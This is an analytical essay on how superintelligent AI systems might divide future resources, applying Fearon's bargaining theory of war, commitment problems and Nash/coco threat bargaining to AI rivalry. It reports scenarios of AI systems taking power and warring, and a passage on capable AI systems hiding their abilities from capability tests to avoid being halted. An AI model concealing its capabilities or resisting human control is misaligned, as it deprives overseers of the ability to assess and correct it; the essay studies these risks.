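# When a Share of the Future Is Worth Less Than None: War, Threats and Commitment Races Between Superintelligences

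## What a share of the future is, and what "no share" means

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task. If such systems are built and act on their own goals, or those of whoever controls them, they may decide what happens to the resources of the Earth, the solar system and eventually other galaxies. Much of the writing about that future focuses on how many independent powers there will be. One possibility is a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can challenge. The alternative is a multipolar settlement, in which several independent powers with different goals each control part of the resources. A party's share is the fraction of the resources it controls. A party can be an AI system, a state, a company or a group of people with a common moral outlook.

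The word "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to take control of everything.

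According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve coordination problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are costly even when no war follows, and a race to colonise space could use up the resources the racers want. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, likewise thinks a single dominant actor seems preferable at first, since it has nobody to fight, but doubts that the full analysis will be so simple.

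The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take the opposite view, using a thought experiment. Suppose that one superintelligence in ten has goals aligned with humanity's. If a single system defeats all the rest, there is a ten per cent chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so humanity will have advocates whatever happens. They judge the large population safer, but add that long-running conflict between the systems could make humanity a civilian casualty. If such conflict is likely enough, it might be better to accept the ten per cent chance with a single winner. The appeal of a share therefore depends on how much of it would remain after war, extortion and threats.

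### Why a party might prefer a certain share

The general argument for compromise does not require AI systems to be friendly or the parties to like one another. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), with the winner imposing its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If victory scores 100 and defeat scores 0, each side's expected score is 50.

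Now suppose they make a deal. The welfarists may remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, but they must start with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not depend on, and keep some of every kind to preserve diversity. The ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as winning outright. Each side then gets 60 for certain, instead of an expected 50 from the race. The extra ten points come from concessions that matter little to the side making them and a great deal to the other.

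How much each party gets still depends on its power. If winning everything is worth 100 to a party and it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, it has no reason to accept a deal worth less than 30. Tomasik works through a case in which the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance and the welfarists 20, using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The rule measures those gains from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails and they race. The welfarists end up with about 34 and the ecologists with about 88, so both do better than by racing, though the welfarists still get much less.

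Many parties value certainty. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, perhaps with a few backups. A tiny part of the future's resources would meet that wish, so she cares about the probability that the compromise holds. If she has one chance in a billion of winning a race for everything, and the compromise has an even chance of holding, the compromise is hundreds of millions of times better for her. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the same reasoning to rival great powers such as the United States and China. It adds that a party less averse to risk can sell certainty to a more cautious one, much as an insurer does.

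The argument is weaker for parties with linear values, for whom twice the resources are worth twice as much, however much they already have. Tomasik gives the example of two machines, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as many staples as possible, where the paperclip machine has twice the power. A guaranteed two thirds of the resources is worth as much to the paperclip machine as a two-thirds chance of everything, and a guaranteed third is worth as much to the staple machine as a one-third chance of everything. If their goals are mutually exclusive and neither minds risk, neither gains by compromise. They might still gain by trading resources, if one needs planets for their metal and the other needs stars for their energy. Parties with increasing returns, which Tomasik thinks are rare, would reject the compromise. If the value of a mind grew with the square of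 its size, half of all matter would yield only a quarter of the maximum value, while a coin toss for all of it would have an expected value of half the maximum.

The egoist has easily satisfied values, meaning that a small share of resources can almost fully meet them. Communities can also have such values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a future in which people with fairly common-sense ideals turn the Milky Way into the society they want, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets something very close to its best possible future. This division depends on the first group gaining little from additional galaxies.

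Both selfish and altruistic values can be linear or easily satisfied. A selfish person might, for example, want 2,000 copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as others collect coins. Forethought also argues that very wealthy people direct more of their spending towards the wants that are slowest to be satisfied, so linear values, admirable or not, may come to direct most resources. Two parties with linear values gain little from trade unless some hybrid good serves both, such as a society of beings who are very happy, which one party values, and very wise, which the other values. Without such a good, a share is only slightly better for these parties than no share, and a modest loss to war or extortion could remove that advantage.

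### Threats, offers, warnings and acts of war

A threat is a declared intention to do something harmful unless the other party meets a demand, when the threatener would not otherwise want to do it. Extortion is obtaining resources or concessions through threats. The condition that the threatener would not otherwise want to do the harm follows the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) contrasts such threats with mere announcements of one's incentives. A country that promises to fight any invader is describing what it would do anyway. A driver who threatens to ram any car that fails to give way has no reason to ram one, either beforehand or afterward, and commits to it only in the hope that other drivers will give way.

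Reichberg and Syse, in *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, report the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection to that condition, which is that a threatener may secretly hope for a refusal as a pretext for harm it wanted to do all along. They reply that the threatener must at least appear reluctant, because a target that expects the harm in any case gains nothing by complying. They also borrow an example to show how a threat differs from a warning. A dancer is warning his partner if he tells her he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time, but he is threatening her if he says he will do it on purpose.

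Offers are hard to tell apart from threats because both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". The usual test, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, compares the proposal with what the recipient's situation would have been without it. A threat includes an outcome worse than that situation, and an offer does not. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it may be an offer from a company selling a life-saving drug.

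The test can be difficult to apply to AI systems. Tomasik imagines factions that run "suffering subroutines", computations that suffer as a by-product of doing something useful. Negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, might hand over stars and planets if the factions switched to programs that don't suffer but need slightly more resources. The factions' proposal to switch is an offer if they would have run the original programs anyway, and extortion if they started running them to get the stars and planets. The programs could be identical in both cases. A party known to make such trades also gives others a reason to create suffering and then demand something for ending it.

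An act of war does not need the target's consent. Reichberg and Syse distinguish coercion, which leaves the target a choice between two evils, from compulsion, which leaves no choice, as when guards handcuff a prisoner and drive him away in a locked van. An AI system that seizes a rival's power stations commits an act of war. If it instead announces that it will wreck them unless the rival hands over a tenth of their output, it makes a threat. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a threat meant to make the target act, rather than refrain from acting, often has to begin with real damage that grows until the target gives in. Such damage counts here as an executed threat, meaning one that the threatener carries out because the target refused the demand.

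Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off. The target suffers the harm, and the threatener, as Clifton notes, loses something by inflicting it and may risk retaliation. A superintelligence might still carry out a threat if it had committed to doing so. Schelling argued that, among humans, a threat works only if the target believes it, and that the surest way to make it believable is a commitment, a binding restriction on one's own later conduct that others can verify. If the threat then fails, both sides would like to undo the commitment but may be unable to.

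Schelling notes that, for deterrence, no threat is too large if the target believes it, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. A threatener therefore has little reason to choose a mild harm. AI systems may also be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can, for instance by handing a decision to a successor whose instructions others can audit. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni writes that this ability could create new ways to cooperate, but could also lead rivals to lock in incompatible demands.

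### Three things "no share" can mean

Whether a share is worth having depends on what the party would have instead. Writers on the subject compare a share with at least three different alternatives, often without saying which one they mean.

In an **empty future**, humanity dies out, nothing succeeds it, and the resources lie unused. Such a future contains nothing good or bad. Forethought uses it as the baseline when concluding that value-destroying threats could make a future of trade and compromise "worse than extinction".

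**A singleton indifferent to the party's values** controls everything and uses it for other purposes. If it fills the galaxies with paperclips, a party that cares about happy lives would value the result the same as an empty future. But an indifferent singleton can also do harm. If it ran suffering subroutines across a million galaxies, even without malice, the result would be far worse than an empty future for a party that cares about suffering. Bostrom says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. A bad singleton has no neighbours to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, as a bad state may have. An indifferent singleton can also be much better than an empty future, since a party with easily satisfied values might get nearly all it wants from a winner that left it one planet.

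A party that stays in the race is **gambling on winning everything**. The expected value of this gamble is the probability of winning times the value of victory, plus the probability of losing times the value of life under whoever wins. A party that expects a harmful winner therefore has much more reason to settle.

Whether a compromise looks good or bad can depend on what it is compared with, as in the example of the ecologists and welfarists. On Tomasik's scale, zero stands for defeat, not an empty future. For a welfarist who cares only about ending the suffering of wild animals, an empty future would score close to 100, because it contains no wild animals. For this welfarist, the compromise at 60 is better than the race at 50 but much worse than an empty future.

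### A formula for the value of a share

This report compares the different losses on its own simplified scale, which the works discussed above do not use. For a party with linear values, an empty future is worth 0, and having all resources and using them undisturbed is worth 1.

**net value = s(1 − w)(1 − e) − r × h**

- *s* is the party's share of all resources.
- *w* is the fraction of that share that war destroys.
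- *e* is the fraction of the remainder that the party surrenders to extortion.
- *h* is the fraction of all resources that others spend on executed threats against what the party values.
- *r* is the harm ratio: how much disvalue a unit of resources can create for the party, divided by the value the same unit could create for it.

Suppose a party's share of the future is 0.30. War destroys a tenth of it, leaving 0.27, and extortion takes a tenth of what is left, leaving 0.243. Others also spend one per cent of all resources carrying out threats against the party. If the harm ratio is 5, those threats reduce the share's value by 0.05, to 0.193. With a harm ratio of 30, the reduction is 0.30 and the share is worth −0.057.

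War and extortion alone can't bring the sum below zero, because neither *w* nor *e* can exceed 1. A party that loses everything to them is as badly off as it would be in an empty future. The last term, the loss from executed threats, can bring the sum below zero. It also doesn't shrink with the party's share, because *h* is a fraction of everybody's resources. A party with two per cent of the future could therefore face as large a loss from executed threats as a party with thirty per cent, and it has much less to offset it.

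The size of the harm ratio depends partly on moral questions and partly on engineering ones. Forethought mentions moral views on which bad things weigh more than good ones, and the possibility that some bad things take far fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them. Nobody knows the ratio for a technology that does not yet exist, and the 5 and the 30 are only illustrations.

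The table shows both results alongside the three comparisons. In the example, a singleton that itself does harm is worth −0.2 to the party.

| What the party would have instead | Value | Share worth 0.193 (harm ratio 5) | Share worth −0.057 (harm ratio 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty future | 0 | better | worse |
| A harmless indifferent singleton | 0 | better | worse |
| A harmful indifferent singleton | −0.2 | better | better |
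| A 30% chance of everything, otherwise a harmless singleton | 0.30 | worse | worse |
| A 30% chance of everything, otherwise a harmful singleton | 0.16 | better | worse |

At the lower harm ratio, a share is worth having unless the party could instead gamble on total control against a harmless rival. At the higher ratio, a share is better only than the certainty that a harmful singleton will rule. The table slightly overstates the value of the gamble, because a race for total control can also destroy resources.

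The first part of the formula needs changing for easily satisfied values. A party that can get 95 per cent of what it wants from a hundredth of all resources loses little if war halves its 30 per cent share. The loss from executed threats does not shrink in the same way. Forethought considers views that count good and bad separately and put an upper limit on the good but not on the bad. It expects a future with even a modest amount of executed threats to have negative value overall on these views. Easily satisfied values therefore protect a party well against war and extortion, but may not protect it against executed threats.

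The formula leaves out the gains from trade, which would raise the value of a share, and the harm that neighbours do without threatening anybody, which would lower it. Its terms also depend on each other. A party that refuses demands loses less to extortion than one that gives in, but it may see more threats carried out against it. Forethought points out that those with the best moral views may be the least willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

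## War between two AI systems over a divisible resource

War lowers the value of a share by *w*, the fraction that fighting destroys. It isn't obvious that *w* would ever be large between highly capable parties. War destroys things that both sides want, so both should prefer a peaceful split that matches the war's likely result. For the political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the central puzzle about war is why rational leaders fail to make such a deal when they know beforehand that fighting will be destructive. Much of the later writing on conflict involving AI systems starts from his answer.

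### The bargaining range

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute a resource worth 1, such as the energy of a group of stars. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B wins everything with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*. A's expected payoff from war is therefore *p* − *a*, and B's is 1 − *p* − *b*.

A peaceful deal gives A a share *x* and leaves B with 1 − *x*. A prefers the deal to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as saying that *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both prefer it if

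**p − a < x < p + b**

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so the range exists whenever fighting causes any loss.

If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side loses 0.15 by fighting, war is worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B, and the remaining 0.30 is lost. Any share for A between 0.45 and 0.75 is better for both than war. A split of 60 to 40 leaves each of them 0.15 better off than fighting.

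Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what the sides are fighting over. Two systems might settle the ownership of many galaxies by a war confined to the solar system, which could damage only a tiny part of the total. If war cost each side only 0.001, the range of deals both prefer to war would run from 0.599 to 0.601, and a very small disagreement about the odds of winning would be enough for them to miss it.

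The possibility of war can reduce the weaker side's share even if nobody fights. In the example, the range guarantees B only 0.25, even if B held half of the resource before A existed. Mohseni (2026) makes this point about people and advanced AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*: an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both parties, and still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met.

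### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

Two parties may fail to find a deal that exists because they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose A believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 40 per cent. If war would also inflict a loss on each side worth 0.15 of the resource, A will accept no share below 0.65 and B will concede no share above 0.55. No split is acceptable to both whenever A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, here 0.30.

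Rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of who would win, so if their estimates differ, one of them must know something the other doesn't. Fearon's example of why they might not share it is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and made no real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about its enemy and knew more about its own recently reformed army. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about that army, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

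The parties can also agree about the odds and still fight if one doesn't know how much war would hurt the other. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning, its losses from fighting would be 0.15, and it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. B's losses from fighting would be either 0.05 or 0.30, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A could demand 0.65, which B would accept in either case, or 0.90, which B would accept only if its losses would be 0.30. The larger demand gives A an even chance of getting 0.90 and an even chance of a war worth 0.45, for an average of 0.675. This is more than 0.65, so A does best by running a 50 per cent risk of war, even though in both cases there is a deal that A and B would prefer to fighting.

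B could announce that it would lose very little in a war, but A would learn nothing from this, because B would gain by saying so whether or not it was true. Fearon proves that, unless A picks its demands at random, a statement that carries no penalty for B changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, B must do something that a less determined party would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, and doing so can itself start a war.

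### Shifting power

Parties that know everything about each other can still fight if their relative strength is about to change. Suppose A and B's near-term use of the resource accounts for 1 per cent of its total value, and later use for 99 per cent. A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but will soon rise to 0.9. Each side loses 0.15 by fighting at either time, and the winner keeps everything from then on.

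If B attacks now, it can expect 1 − 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If it waits, a war would be worth less than nothing to it, so A can then demand all of the later value. The most A can give B in compensation is all of the near-term use, which is worth 0.01, so B does far better by attacking now.

War now is worth 0.35 to each side, so both would prefer any permanent split that gave A between 0.35 and 0.65. But A can't bind itself to such a split, and B knows that A will gain by demanding more once it is stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an attack.

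In Fearon's model the rising side makes the demands, which is why B ends up with only 0.01. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining side, B, makes the offers. B then has to give A only what A could get by fighting, so B keeps about 0.26 if it waits. B still prefers to attack, because it expects to get 0.35 that way. The table shows how much B gets by waiting under power shifts of different sizes.

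| A's later chance of winning | B's result from waiting if A sets the terms | B's result from waiting if B sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

B attacks if the figure is below 0.35. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to cause a war if A sets the terms, but a rise to 0.8 does not cause one if B sets them.

Under Powell's general rule, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the resource after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting. In the example, A could secure 0.35 by fighting now and about 0.74 by fighting later, a rise of about 0.39, which exceeds the surplus of 0.30.

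The result also depends on how war does its damage. In the example, each side loses a flat 0.15. In much of Powell's analysis, war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, as with *w* in the formula for the value of a share. If the fraction is 30 per cent, B still expects 0.35 from attacking now. But a later war is worth less to A than it was with the flat loss, because A bears most of the damage. If B makes the offers, it can keep about 0.38 by waiting, so it doesn't attack.

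This problem is especially hard for AI systems because most of the value lies in the far future. If the near term held half of the total value, A could give B that entire half, and B would have no reason to attack. But nothing within reach today is worth much compared with other galaxies. A could instead give up some of the sources of its growing strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by doing this, because it avoids being attacked, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains. An AI system might similarly share its hardware or its improved designs.

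An advantage in striking first has much the same effect. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked first and 0.4 if B did. If war would lose each side the equivalent of 0.15 of the resource, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 0.45, which adds up to more than the whole resource. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that keeps talking gives the other the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders thought them very large in 1914, but the same powers had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks they more likely narrow the range of workable deals and so make other problems harder to solve.

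*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) combines a shift in power with hidden intentions. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, and its rival doesn't know whether it would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The rival must decide whether to attack before the advantage exists. The leading state has to prove that it would hold back, whereas in most models of a crisis a state tries to prove that it is willing to fight.

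### Stakes that the parties cannot divide

Energy and matter are easy to divide, but some stakes are not. Fearon's example is the dispute over the Spanish throne, which helped start the Franco-Prussian War. He accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle make war rational, but thinks this rarely explains real wars, because states can usually pay each other or link one dispute to another. They could also take turns or draw lots, as some Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts without a war.

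Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Suppose A and B want something that only one of them can have. A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, but fighting would leave each side worse off by 0.15 of the prize's value. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, while war is worth 0.45 and 0.25, so both prefer the lottery, just as they would prefer a simulated war with the same odds. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing and could still expect 0.25 from fighting, so the obstacle is that B can't commit to accepting the result.

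Some disputes over AI are hard to settle for a related reason, which is that the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives two examples, a right for AI systems to improve themselves and an off-switch under human control. A compromise that allows limited self-improvement also shifts some power to the AI systems, which they can then use to reopen the bargain. Powell's analysis suggests that small shifts in power are less dangerous than a sudden large one, because the sides can adjust the terms as they go.

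### Whether superintelligence removes these causes

Better reasoning does not remove these causes by itself. A made no mistake in its calculations when it demanded 0.90 without knowing B's cost of war, yet it chose a 50 per cent risk of war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues more generally that such failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so advances in AI may not fix them by default.

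*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, considers two ways highly capable systems might still fight. The systems might be unable to avoid a conflict that is costly for all of them, or the conflict might not be costly by their own standards. The second post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, defines a costly conflict as one where some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. By this definition, every war in the examples so far is costly.

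AI systems may have ways of avoiding such wars that states lack. A state can't let a rival read its leader's mind, but an AI system could let a rival inspect its code or run a copy of it. If Japan and Russia had been AI systems in 1904, each could have sent a copy of its negotiator to a sealed computer that both had checked. The copies could have compared their secrets, worked out each side's odds of winning and sent out only a proposed split. Russia would have learned from the proposal that its position was weak, without learning Japan's plan of attack.

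A party may also refuse to reveal a secret because the other side would use it to drive a harder bargain. Conditional disclosure is meant to solve this problem by having each party reveal its information only if the other has bound itself not to exploit it. In the example with the unknown cost of war, A could bind itself to demand 0.64 if B proves that its cost is 0.05, and 0.76 if B proves that its cost is 0.30. There is then no war, and A averages 0.70 instead of 0.675. B gets 0.36 instead of 0.35 if its cost is low, and 0.24 instead of 0.10 if it is high.

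Inspection could also help with shifts in power. If A could rewrite itself to keep to an even split after becoming stronger, and B could verify this, B would have no reason to attack.

These remedies need technology that works and that both parties dare to use. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on how artificial agents can learn to make commitments, warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that the parties may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Clifton and colleagues add that there may be basic computational limits on how far a system can prove what it knows or what it will do. They also say that early in the development of advanced AI, when several systems are gaining power quickly, strategic pressures may make it risky to adopt tools for cooperation. A system that opened itself to inspection then might, for instance, reveal a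 weakness or lose its lead.

Mohseni describes another reason for secrecy in that period. Suppose people would halt an AI system if they knew it was highly capable. If highly capable systems are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them will hide their ability, including those whose goals match people's. People then learn nothing from a capability test in exactly the case where they need to know. Holding a rising system to an agreement is also hard because it may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni concludes that commitments are most likely to work if the parties make them while the weaker side still has some leverage.

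Most of these obstacles are worst when the systems are changing fast. Two mature systems whose relative power had settled, and which could inspect each other reliably, would have little reason to fight over a divisible resource. The risk of war is therefore probably concentrated in the early period, before the systems have secured their shares. A war then could still be very damaging, because it could determine who gets everything afterwards.

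### How hard AI systems are to measure

Goldstein argues that information failures and shifts in power are unusually likely in a conflict between humans and AI. He restricts the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Far stronger systems would lose almost nothing in a conflict with people, much as people lose almost nothing by stepping on an anthill, so the bargaining model would be of little use.

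One of Goldstein's reasons is that nobody knows how to turn test scores, such as the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice exam, into a chance of victory. There would be no record of earlier wars, and the fighting might be over control of information or parts of the internet instead of territory. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and people have little insight into how they reach their goals. Both sides could be equally unsure, so uncertainty alone doesn't produce disagreement. But Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to analyse evidence differently, and some human leaders to be overconfident because they don't believe AI systems could be real opponents.

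Some of these difficulties would be smaller between two AI systems. If they had similar designs, they might interpret evidence in similar ways and understand each other's weaknesses better than people could. But they would have no history of war to learn from either, and their abilities could still jump suddenly. Goldstein thinks these jumps could come from training with more data and computing power, or from AI systems improving themselves. A declining side would have little time to build its strength, find allies or reach an agreement.

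Goldstein also considers how destructive a war would become. In his example, two sides get 0.4 each if both fight a limited war and 0.1 each if both fight a total war. Limited war is better for both, but a side that expects its opponent to fight a total war does better to fight one too. Human enemies have sometimes kept to limits that both could recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. Goldstein fears that humans and AI systems would lack such shared limits, because AI systems may have no cities or civilians for their opponents to spare. Two AI systems would be more alike, so they might, for example, agree not to attack each other's data centres. Such limits would reduce *w* even if they didn't prevent the war.

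### Why aligning each system may not be enough

These wars could still happen if every AI system were intent-aligned, meaning that it did what its overseers wanted. Intent alignment concerns only the relationship between one system and its own overseers. If two groups of people want the same resource, their aligned systems inherit the dispute, along with any secrets and any expected shift in power.

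Clifton and colleagues ask whether aligned systems could end up in wars that none of their overseers would endorse after proper reflection. They describe several ways this could happen. Developers might lock in designs that can't solve problems of information and commitment. AI systems might unintentionally corrupt the preferences of the people they serve. Or a catastrophe might leave overseers unable to correct a system that had misunderstood what they wanted. The series also mentions a possible "flash war" between AI systems.

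Clifton and colleagues also doubt that alignment is always necessary for reducing conflict. Even if a system ends up with goals its developers didn't intend, changes to its early training might make those goals less spiteful or less risk-seeking. People would have lost control, but preventing a war might still make outcomes worse than extinction less likely. Work on conflict could therefore be worth doing even for those who expect alignment to fail.

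### When conflict is not a cost

The bargaining range depends on the assumption that each side cares only about its own share. A spiteful system also values its rival's losses. Inspection and binding promises can't prevent a war that both sides want, so spite is a different kind of problem from secrecy or shifting power.

In the first example, a peaceful division remains possible even if A is very spiteful. A has a 0.6 chance of winning, war costs each side 0.15, and A will accept any share above 0.45. Now suppose A values each unit that B loses as much as a unit of its own. Because war would leave B with only 0.25 on average, A will now accept nothing below 0.60. B is not spiteful and will still concede up to 0.75. The range of shares that both sides would accept is half as wide as before, and A's spite has improved its bargaining position by raising the minimum it will accept.

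If B is equally spiteful, B will concede no more than 0.60 and the range shrinks to a single point. In this example, the range disappears when the product of the two spite levels exceeds 1, leaving no deal that both prefer to war. A system that values its rival's losses twice as much as its own gains would therefore still make a deal with a rival whose spite level was below a half.

A strong taste for risk can also make a system prefer war to a fixed share. Powell's lottery offers the same gamble with less destruction, so if both sides can commit to accepting the result, this preference is less of an obstacle to a settlement than spite.

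Nobody knows whether training would produce spite strong enough to matter, but a system could be spiteful even if spite served no purpose for it. Clifton and colleagues suggest choosing training environments that don't favour spite, and studying how such preferences arise.

### Waste without war

Many models of war leave out the cost of the weapons that keep the peace. Powell shows that a state may choose to fight if permanent deterrence would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose A and B each hold half of the resource and must each spend 40 per cent of their half on defence forever. Each then has 0.30 of the resource left. If A has a 0.5 chance of winning and fighting would lose it 0.15, a war that ended the need for weapons would be worth 0.35 to A. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might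 drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

A race to colonise space could waste resources even if neither side had weapons. The economist Robin Hanson calls this kind of waste "burning the cosmic commons". Suppose A and B both want an unclaimed galaxy worth 1, and the first to arrive keeps it. Each can make its ships faster by burning more of the resources it already has. If neither burns anything extra, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.50. If both burn an extra 0.30, the chances are still even, but each expects to gain only 0.20. Neither can safely hold back, because a slightly faster ship would turn an even chance into a certain win. Both can therefore keep burning more until most of the galaxy's value is gone.

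The systems could avoid this waste by dividing the galaxies between them before either sends out ships. But each would need to trust the other not to launch early, because a fast ship with a long head start might be impossible to catch.

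## A bargain in which one side can cheaply harm the other

Two AI systems that avoid both war and a wasteful race still have to agree on how to divide the future, and one side may be able to make failing to agree much worse for the other. It can then get a better deal without doing any harm, because the other side will accept a smaller share to avoid being harmed.

### Nash's bargaining game with threats

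The mathematician John Nash first studied bargaining with a fixed disagreement point, which is the outcome if the two sides don't agree. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he extended the analysis to situations in which threats play a role. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and the two commitments together determine the disagreement point. The sides then divide whatever they can gain over that point by agreeing. Since both gain by agreeing, neither has to carry out its threat.

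The division is easiest to calculate when both sides have linear values and can transfer resources to each other one for one, a condition that economists call transferable utility. Each side then gets its payoff at the disagreement point plus half of the surplus. If the sides can get *V* together, and *dA* and *dB* are their payoffs if talks fail, A gets

**V/2 + (dA − dB)/2**

and B gets the rest of *V*. A can therefore gain as much by lowering B's payoff at the disagreement point as by raising its own.

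In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) call this result the cooperative-competitive value, or "coco value". They show that several rival theories of bargaining with threats, including Nash's, lead to it when two fully informed parties can transfer utility. Their method splits the game into two parts. In one, the sides act as a team, choose whatever gives the largest total utility and share it equally. In the other, a purely hypothetical contest, each tries to outdo its opponent, and the outcome determines how much utility the weaker side transfers to the stronger.

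Their example has two hot-dog sellers who each choose between an airport, with demand for 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, with demand for 100. One earns $1 per hot dog and the other $2. If both go to the same place, they split the sales equally. Their combined earnings are highest, at $240, if the $1 seller takes the airport and the $2 seller takes the beach. If talks fail, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. An agreement therefore adds $90 to their combined earnings. Each gets $45 of that, so they end up with $95 and $145.

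Each seller would go to the beach anyway if there were no deal, so neither is making a threat. The formula gives less appealing results when one side can do something purely to hurt the other.

### Three divisions of 100 units

Suppose A and B can divide 100 units if they agree and get none of them if they don't. If neither can harm the other, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each gets 50.

Now suppose A can make B lose 60 by giving up 10 itself. A commits to doing this if talks fail, which moves the disagreement point to (−10, −60). An agreement is now worth 170 more in total than failure, and each side gains half, or 85. A ends up with 75 and B with 25.

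If A can inflict a loss of 160 on B while still losing only 10 itself, the disagreement point is (−10, −160) and each side gains 135 by agreeing. The formula gives A 125 and B −25, which is possible only if B owns something besides the 100 units, such as stars it already controls, and hands over 25 units of that too. If B owns nothing else, A takes all 100 units. B still accepts getting nothing, because it would lose 160 by refusing.

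In the formula for the value of a share, *e* is the fraction that B surrenders to extortion. It is 0.5 in the second example, and 1 in the third if B owns nothing else. An outsider would still see nothing wrong with these deals, because nobody destroys anything and A never spends the 10 units.

A's gain from a threat is half the difference between the harm to B and the cost to A. In the second example, A can turn 10 units of resources into 60 units of disvalue, so the harm ratio is 6. If the ratio were 11, A could take B's entire half by threatening to spend the same 10 units.

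A gains nothing from a threat that would hurt A more than it would hurt B. Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two games in which each player gets 2 if they cooperate. In the first game, the first player can cut the other's payoff to 0 without losing anything, and the coco value gives the first player 3 and the other 1. In the second, the first player would lose a lot by doing so, and the coco value gives each player 2. An older rule gives 3 and 1 in both games because it considers only what each side could guarantee itself alone and ignores how much the punishment would hurt the player who carries it out.

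The formula assumes linear values. A party with easily satisfied values might hand over even more units to avoid the same harm, because most of its units matter little to it.

### A reward for building weapons

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the coco value encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting their opponents. If A gains an option that it doesn't care about but B would pay $1,000 to avoid, A can demand $500 for not using it.

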